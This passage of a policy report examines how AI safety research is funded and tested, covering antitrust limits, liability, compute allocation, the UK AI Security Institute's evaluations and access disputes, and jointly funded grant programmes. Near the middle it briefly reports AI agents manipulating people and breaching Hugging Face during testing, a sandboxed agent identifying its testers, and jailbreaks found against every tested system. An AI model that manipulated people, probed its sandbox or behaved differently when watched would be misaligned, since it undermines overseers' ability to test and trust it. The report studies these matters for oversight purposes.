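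Competition law may discourage this. US antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also create legal risk. A joint pause is probably the riskiest of these ideas, because it looks like an agreement to supply less. Swapping test results should be easier to defend. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines, which had recognised the benefits of collaboration between competitors.

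Felstead accepts that developers' fears may be exaggerated, but argues that even a small chance of prosecution can deter them. He wants new laws or official guidance to protect genuine safety work. That seems worthwhile, and it would cost far less than a research programme. It is hard to know how much more research companies would share as a result, because one that doesn't want to share its results can always cite antitrust law as the reason.

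Legal cooperation would still leave some research undone. In the study of lonely teenagers, five developers with 3 per cent each would together capture 15 per cent of the value, or £7.5 million, which is less than the study's £10 million cost. They also share an interest in not publishing a result that makes all their products look bad.

### Making developers pay

Some people object to taxpayers funding safety research at all, because AI companies create the risks and earn the revenue. The most serious alternative to a public programme is for governments to make those companies liable for harm or require them to do the research.

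Liability raises s, because a developer that has to compensate people hurt by its product saves money by preventing the harm. In the example of the teenagers, a legal duty that raised the developer's share of the value from 3 to 25 per cent would make the study worth £12.5 million to it, enough to cover the cost. The study could then go ahead without officials having to choose it or taxpayers having to fund it.

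Lawsuits already provide cases to learn from. Strauss and colleagues cite suits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots, which have personalities, are addictive and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also count nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers.

Lawsuits, however, need evidence that the missing research would supply. A parent may be able to show what a chatbot told one child, but showing that a design feature harms children in general takes a large study with the company's data. Liability also discourages the company from running that study, since the plaintiff's lawyers could use the results. Detailed logs may reveal bias or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues think this is partly why companies keep them private. The threat of lawsuits is even less effective at deterring companies from risking a very large disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it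 owns.

Mandatory duties avoid some of these problems. A government could require developers to run particular tests, report incidents or open their data to researchers. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access: approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. They compare this to US banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and the law protects them from lawsuits over good-faith reports. Similar protection for AI developers would reduce the penalty for investigating their own failures. Strauss and colleagues work at a project devoted to AI disclosure, so they could be expected to favour this remedy, but their evidence on missing data supports it.

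A regulator can only mandate tests that exist, and many of the tests for rare or new faults don't exist yet. Experts who don't work for the company also have to check the results. Mandates could replace much of what governments might otherwise spend on testing finished products, but regulators would still need independent research to work out what to require. If the objection is only to using taxes, a levy on developers could pay for that research.

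### Computing power that grants can't buy

Some safety research needs an AI developer's own chips and unreleased models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the data, computing power and skilled staff behind AI research have moved from universities to private laboratories. A grant can pay an academic's salary and rent some chips, but it doesn't change how a developer divides its computing power between safety and other work.

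In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. Gan models one developer over an 18-month period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The model assumes that the company starts by using 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research (making models more powerful), 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety. For comparison, Gan cites Anthropic's figure for one week of 2026, when the company used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety.

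The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk of it at any moment is:

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from having a model of a given capability in use, k is the risk from each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total of λ over the whole period. Because S reduces all later risk in the same proportion, safety research does more good early than late. It also has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

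The extra computing power can come from customers, who then get a worse service until the period ends, or from capability research, which delays better models. A delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also keeps each generation of risky models in use for longer. Gan compares how much risk each option removes per unit of service that customers lose.

Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or to slow research depends on whether the research chips can switch to serving customers immediately afterwards. If they can, delay is expensive and taking computing power from customers is better, removing 0.084 units of risk compared with 0.062 for slowing research. If they can't, slowing research is better, removing 0.111 units. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all the computing power at the end.

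The better choice also depends on how the developer already divides its computing power. If capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, slowing it is the cheaper option either way. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan concludes that computing power for extra safety work should be taken from capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the share for research alone could be below the threshold.

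In the model, the possible gains are large. Suppose the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 per cent of the service they would have had over the period. Raising safety to a constant 14.8 per cent of computing power, all of it taken from customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Starting safety at more than a third of computing power and then tapering off cuts the probability to 51 per cent. Both the 75 per cent and the judgment about how well safety research works come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present either as an estimate. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the tapering plan reduces it to 14 per cent, and the choice between customers and research stays the same.

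No grant programme could make a shift of this size. A government could offer to buy computing power from the developer, but Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so the government would be bidding against customers. The developer would have to move its chips voluntarily or be required to by law. Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce the split. But a company required to use 15 per cent of its computing power for safety could relabel some of its other research as safety work, and the regulator would need staff who understood the work well enough to object.

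### Safety work that makes models more capable

The labels are hard to enforce, partly because alignment research can also improve a company's products. Such research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's models prominent. Public money for similar work could speed up the development that worries the government and pay for improvements that companies would have made anyway.

Under the funding rule, a method that makes a model much more useful has a high s, so a public funder can usually leave it to the company. Studies of harm across many products have a low s and do less to improve any one model. The division isn't perfect because a developer can train a model against a published test, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with an alignment audit.

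Gan also examines the case where a regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. As long as safety work doesn't advance capability, a good fixed rule does at most 0.15 percentage points worse than the best rule chosen with full knowledge, under the same 11.5 per cent limit. When safety work might advance capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points if the research chips can later serve customers, because the regulator is too cautious. Customers lose less when safety work also improves models, so the regulator could have moved more computing power into it without exceeding the limit.

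## How a government safety institute works

AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It tests frontier models before release, tells the developers what it finds and publishes some of the results. In September 2026, though, Anthropic launched a model without giving AISI access first.

### One evaluation from start to finish

According to The Indian Express, AISI's work on a new model starts with a voluntary agreement in which the developer gives the institute access before deployment. Some agreements go beyond testing, such as AISI's memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research.

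Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through this process in the spring of 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws, but let a small number of users test it. AISI was one of them, according to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*.

AISI tested the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and with simulations of longer attacks, in which each step depends on the one before. It found continued improvement on the challenges and a significant improvement on the simulations. The model did better with more computing power, so a tester with a small budget would have underestimated it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that AISI had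 explicitly instructed the model to attack and given it access. The tests therefore couldn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted.

AISI reports its findings privately to the developer, so that the company can fix faults before criminals learn about them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before models are widely used. AISI also published an account of its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, which two ministers cited in an open letter telling company boards to take cybersecurity more seriously. The account gave them a source other than Anthropic, which was selling the model.

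Whittaker writes in *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published* that AISI keeps the full details of its methods secret because the work is sensitive. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models but combines their results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government says that protection varies between companies. A ranking would help customers choose better-protected models, but a developer expecting to come last might stop sharing its models with AISI.

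MPs have had trouble getting information too. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

### Staff, software and research

AISI pays less than the private sector but has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One attraction is that its staff can study unreleased models from several companies, while a researcher at OpenAI normally sees only OpenAI's. If AISI lost that access, it would probably find it harder to recruit.

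It also recruits from inside government. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. AISI works with the national security agencies to prepare for new threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Those agencies know things about real attackers that a company usually doesn't, which should help AISI decide what to test for.

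AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use or change. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect runs the model on the tasks and records what happens, so another team can repeat the test without rebuilding everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. They think it could become the industry's standard tool and make it cheaper to start new testing firms. Developers benefit from Inspect too, but a company that had built it would have captured little of its value, so it is a good use of public money under the funding rule.

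AISI can do some of its research without special access. The institute compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on their developers' computers. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for safeguards because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Governments now have less time to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open one.

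AISI also ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in the journal Science. According to a count by Strauss and colleagues, this is one of the subjects that companies neglect.

A public programme doesn't automatically cover the research that companies leave out. Companies leave bias largely to universities, and when the government renamed AISI in 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government instead gave AISI a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

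Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about AISI taking on too much, and think it should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most important asset and have limited time. AISI already gives grants, so following this advice would mean handing that work to someone else.

### What the tests have found

AISI's pre-deployment evaluations identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its department's 2025–26 annual report. This total is hard to interpret because one flaw that lets anyone get instructions for a biological weapon matters more than fifty that produce rude jokes, and the developer might have found some of the flaws itself a week later. The credits to AISI in developers' system cards are better evidence, because a company gains little by admitting that a government team found a flaw in its product.

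In the trends report, one measure of whether safeguards improve is how long AISI's specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works generally and not just for a single request. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

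That is a real improvement, though AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. A jailbreak that takes seven hours would deter a casual attacker but probably not a criminal gang. Developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so the improvement isn't all due to AISI. To judge its contribution, outsiders would need a list of each fault, the date AISI reported it and the change the developer made. The total number of vulnerabilities and the jailbreak times aren't enough.

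AISI's longest series of results is on cyber-attacks. Models completed under 9 per cent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around half in 2025. That year, for the first time, a model completed a task that would need an expert with up to ten years' experience. AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete without human help. In 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for some cyber tasks.

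By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by eight, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28. A government that planned its cyber defences around the eight-month estimate would have them ready far too late.

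Developers publish cyber test results for their own models, but they normally can't test a rival's model before release. AISI can give several companies' models the same tasks and track the results over years, so its trend data are more useful than any one company's figures.

AISI's newest result suggests it is running out of hard tests. It spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Both models did original security research along the way, which AISI hadn't seen before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI plans to try the test on other companies' models.

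AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can do more than the test showed. But the result could overstate what the models would achieve in real attacks. The simulated company had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with an attack, as a thief with an unprotected copy could.

Testing has its own dangers. In July 2026, AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, link to the report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) as a case in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people. They compare it with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the same month.

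AISI had met a milder form of the problem in April. It put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. OpenClaw still worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A model that can identify its tester might behave better than usual during the test. AISI therefore has to solve the same containment problems as the developers, and other testers can learn from both cases because AISI published them.

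### The access dispute of 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Similar American bodies did get access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote to the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had not shared the model with any organisation outside the US. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider turn towards protectionism among American technology companies.

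According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the government answered that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This was true, but testing OpenAI's model provides no information about a fault in Anthropic's.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished reviewing that model first.

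Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't list them all. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

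A 17-day interruption is short for most research, but it can cover the whole period in which a pre-release test is useful. If Politico's account is right, customers were using the September models before AISI could examine them. The dispute also showed that AISI could be denied access to a model in two ways. Anthropic could decide not to share one, or the US government could ask a willing company to hold one back, and British ministers could only negotiate in either case.

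### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help build their successors. The government published their warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the next day. The directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They see no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

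The directors are most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones without human involvement. They think this has come much closer in recent months, and that clear signs of it might appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the evidence in the letter comes from three years of AISI's own research and from data supplied by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. The magazine reports that in August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of research tasks at Anthropic, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the company's research substantially involved AI, but Anthropic had not yet recorded AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

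At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents but not how good the work is, and six days of agent labour might save a researcher only an afternoon if most of it fails.

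The directors also see a danger in partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a missed error could affect the next generation of models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raised a similar worry about automated alignment research.

According to the letter, a shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data comes from the developers' own assessments, so on the question that worries the directors most, AISI depends on companies for evidence as well as access. It can measure how well a model attacks a simulated network, but it can't measure from outside how much of Anthropic's research Claude now does.

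The letter also points out that developers increasingly use their strongest models inside the company for months before release, and might never release some of them. This affects how AISI works, because pre-deployment testing is based on the assumption that most of the danger begins when customers get the model. If an institute waits for the release candidate, the model could have spent months writing code for its successor before it is tested. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already noted that risks were now emerging during development.

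AISI promised draft standards, which will be voluntary, on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, but so far he has asked companies to be open rather than required it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI wrote in its October post that it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, although the practices it helps to develop could later inform formal standards.

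### Voluntary and compulsory access

Most safety institutes, like AISI, have no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. The institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore, for example, do research, run tests and give advice without this power.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's written answers don't show that it is obeying the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access through the model's interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,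 whichever is higher.

If a developer refuses to have a model tested, AISI has to accept the refusal, while the Commission can fine the developer. The Commission can also insist on testing models that developers would rather nobody examined, where independent testing matters most. Under a voluntary system, companies will tend to submit more of the models they are confident about.

The law's main duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they don't give the Commission a general right to test every model before release. They would be hard to apply to a model that only American partners could use, or one that the developer used only internally. AISI's agreements can cover unreleased models, but only if the developer agrees.

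Compulsion could also make companies less helpful. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off, which revealed more about their underlying ability than testing the customer version would have. A developer ordered to provide access might offer only the customer version and have its lawyers answer every question. The Commission could ask for more, but it would have to know what to ask for. A company engineer who wants the test to succeed can point out a weak filter that officials wouldn't think to ask about.

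We can't yet tell how large this drawback is, because the Commission has had its power for only a few months. The comparison with AISI also makes the voluntary system look slightly better than it is. Developers cooperate with AISI partly because they hope to avoid legislation, so some of their goodwill may depend on the possibility that Britain will compel them.

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after the election, and proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. In the summer of 2026 Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the risks had been largely hypothetical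 when Labour made its promise but no longer were, citing the thousands of unknown security flaws that Mythos had found. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

Making AISI the regulator would pose the greatest risk to its relations with developers. The people who now ask a company's engineers about their mistakes would also decide whether to prosecute the company. Britain could separate these jobs. Parliament would require developers to provide access, another body would enforce that requirement, and AISI would carry out the tests. Developers would still know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator, but AISI's staff wouldn't be threatening them with fines.

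A British legal duty would help more against a reluctant company than against the White House. If it had existed in September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between a British law and a request from their own government. They might well have delayed their British launches and kept selling in America. The EU would face the same problem, though it can threaten to close a much larger market.

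A limited duty still seems worth having, because it would cover developers that withhold a model for their own reasons and require little change from those that already cooperate. To address the problem in the directors' letter, the duty would have to apply once a company starts relying on a model for its own research, even if no customer ever uses it. Developers would object that this exposes their most valuable secrets, and AISI would need more technical staff to examine models throughout development. Britain could also impose the duty more easily on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than on a company that does its research in California.

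## How jointly funded programmes are built

AISI can't make a developer hand over a model, but it has persuaded several developers to help pay for research by outsiders. Its Alignment Project pools their money with contributions from governments and philanthropies. Such a fund can pay for work that no single developer would profit from and use computing power that governments don't own. But it also means companies are paying for research into their own products, so it matters who chooses the projects and whether the fund can survive losing a backer.

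### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. At the launch, DSIT said backers could offer research grants, cloud computing, or venture capital for alignment start-ups. Venture capital suits start-ups with something to sell, so the grants are left for work with no obvious customer. More backers joined in February 2026 and raised the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

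OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services and up to $1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute for research in Canada. Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, but AISI doesn't list the amounts. It is unclear whether Amazon's credits count towards the £27 million. If they do, the fund has less than that much cash for expenses that credits can't cover, such as a mathematician's salary.

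The website for AISI's fund, *The Alignment Project*, lists 16 backers, but Google, Meta and xAI are not among them. They could still use any technique that the grantees publish, so OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for research that also helps their competitors. Voluntary funds tend to stay small because companies can benefit from them without contributing.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

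AISI opened the competition on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September. The first application was short, with up to 500 words for the problem and approach, 500 for the planned outputs and timetable, and 200 for the budget, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. An economist or a mathematician who had never worked on AI could therefore propose an idea with little work.

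Applicants could be of any nationality, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, non-profit or company. Most PhD students could therefore join a team but not lead one, as AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains. Only some of the backers were willing to fund companies.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assigned them to research sponsors, specialists who judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. An application had to pass on all five. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, so if AISI kept to it, the sponsors assessed more than 100 applications a day. The short application form made that possible, but the sponsors would have had little time to understand ideas from unfamiliar fields, which the fund was meant to attract.

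The sponsors shortlisted 101 proposals. Over about four weeks, they helped each team improve its research methods, budget and explanation of how the results would make AI safer. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and a moderation board decided the outcome. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped to write.

Roughly one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those got funding, for a total of sixty projects. About 94 per cent of all rejections came at the first stage, where AISI's own sponsors judged the applications. The independent panel assessed only the shortlisted applications. AISI gave no individual feedback to applicants it turned down at the first stage, so they had little way of knowing whether their idea was weak or the reader had misunderstood it.

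### What the grants pay for

Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all eligible costs. The average is about £450,000 if the 60 projects share the full £27 million. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a new non-profit with three employees may have trouble paying them in the meantime.

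The grantee owns the results but gives the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use them, which the project can extend to others. This arrangement is sensible for safety research because a start-up can still build a business on its work, while AISI could pass a useful method to every developer, including those that contributed nothing to the project.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their project concerns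 what an AI system should remember and forget.

Neither project would do much for a developer's sales next year, so both are good candidates for shared funding. A third, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is a less clear candidate. They are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which any developer would gladly pay for.

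LawZero's grant also shows how small the field is. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. So do Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board chose the projects, not the advisers. It also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. These assurances would be more convincing if AISI also published who had stepped aside from which decisions.

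### What OpenAI gets for $7.5 million

OpenAI's grant of £5.6 million ($7.5 million) allows AISI to fund more of the good proposals it had already vetted. OpenAI says the grant doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also backs the project, helps administer the grant.

AISI's guidance to applicants, however, allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI could have given up a right that the other funders kept. The dates also support OpenAI's statement. AISI planned to make its decisions in November 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, when it would have been late to start scoring proposals.

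Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, were backers from the beginning. AISI hasn't published whether either scored applications. Separate criteria can be harmless, as when Canada's institute had to check that its money went to Canadian research. But a company could use its own criteria to pass over a project that might embarrass it. AISI could settle the matter by publishing each funder's criteria and whose money paid for each grant.

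Even a funder with no say in which projects are selected can decide not to give again, and grantees know this. Studies of other industries suggest that such pressure can affect findings, but a company that picks the projects has a much more direct way to avoid unfavourable ones.

### The second round that didn't open

In February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

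The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the first round were leaving. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit there, while continuing to advise the institute. He founded the non-profit, called Resolution, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment non-profit. More of the AISI team were to follow.

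Irving writes warmly about AISI and doesn't connect his departure with the fund. Money may have mattered too, because AISI had awarded the whole £27 million in the first round and would have needed new pledges for a second. But money was probably easier to find than sponsors, who had to know the field well enough to improve other people's proposals.

Nothing equivalent has replaced the fund. AISI expects to offer more academic grants, but AISI's *Grants* lists only two schemes, both older than the Alignment Project. One is the Challenge Fund, which makes smaller grants. The other is for research on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids, and its 20 projects have already been chosen.

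Resolution is working on the same problem, but while the Alignment Project spread its money over 60 teams in eight countries, Resolution wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in one building in Berkeley. Its founders think that researchers from different branches of alignment theory need to exchange ideas more often than every six months. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the Alignment Project's funding, and may later make grants to others.

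Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer, partly because they might find that alignment is harder than companies hope, and they want to be free to say so publicly. They also admit that the field is short of experienced people to lead new teams and that Resolution could make the shortage worse. This has already affected AISI, where a fund with 16 backers turned out to depend on a handful of staff. The backers could have made the fund more resilient by paying for permanent grant managers as well as grants.

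### A fund run by the companies themselves

The AI Safety Fund, which four companies set up in 2023, has a little over a quarter as much money as the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences, two family foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed, but no government did.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first, acting as an intermediary between the developers and the researchers. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. The Forum then took over the fund and now manages its grants for independent tests of the developers' models.

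The Forum may well choose good projects. It knows what developers need, and it can probably get a useful result adopted faster than a university could. But researchers who want to show that all the leading models share a serious fault now have to apply to an organisation whose members sell those models. The fund's independence depended on having an outside manager, and the companies could have kept that arrangement by hiring another.

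### Paying in credits

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab relies more heavily on companies, but for a different kind of work. The government announced the lab in October 2026 as part of a package worth around £600 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The lab will detect biological threats and use AI to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

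Alongside the government's £100 million, OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's announcement. Both companies also promise access to powerful models they don't offer to everyone, and Anthropic promises technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but promises only to "look to provide" access to its models.

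The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, companies and charities. The government didn't name the members or say whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have seats. This matters less than it would for alignment research, because the laboratory will mostly use the companies' models rather than evaluate them. It would matter more if the laboratory's scientists found that one of those models made it much easier to design a pathogen. The announcement doesn't cover who could publish that finding.

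Credits also create a problem when they run out. Suppose the laboratory spends both the public money and the full £200 million in credits evenly over five years. Each year it would have £20 million in cash and £40 million in credits. In the sixth year, the government would have to triple its contribution to carry on the same work at the same prices. The laboratory could instead switch to cheaper models, but only if its scientists hadn't built everything around Claude or GPT. Having two rival suppliers helps, as long as the staff regularly run the same work on both.

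A research fund that loses a cash donor can get the money from someone else, but a biosecurity laboratory that loses Anthropic also loses Anthropic's models, which no other donor can replace.

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry it regulates have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) since it was founded in 1980. HEI studies how air pollution affects health, and each side pays about half of its core budget. Carmakers had reason to join because they needed research that the EPA would believe. A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act had made them responsible for showing that new emission controls didn't create unreasonable health risks.

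HEI has an independent board, and a committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies, so neither side chooses them. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing studies, reviews each final report and writes a commentary on it. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, whichever side they help, and takes no position on what the regulations should be.

The most important test of this arrangement concerned a study that HEI hadn't funded. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

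Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and didn't want to hand the records to opponents of the rule, so Harvard asked HEI to organise a reanalysis instead. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which got full access to the data. The team checked a sample of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations and then analysed the data in other ways.

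Krewski and colleagues (2000), in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*, put the difference in death rates at 28 per cent, very close to the original 26. The link between particles and deaths held up in most of the alternative analyses. They also found that the link was stronger among people with less education and that, in the larger study, sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths as well, which made it harder to blame particles alone. The original researchers had not emphasised either finding.

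Carmakers paid half of HEI's core budget, and the result supported a rule that much of industry opposed. This was a hard test, with a lot of money at stake, but a single case can't prove that HEI is always independent.

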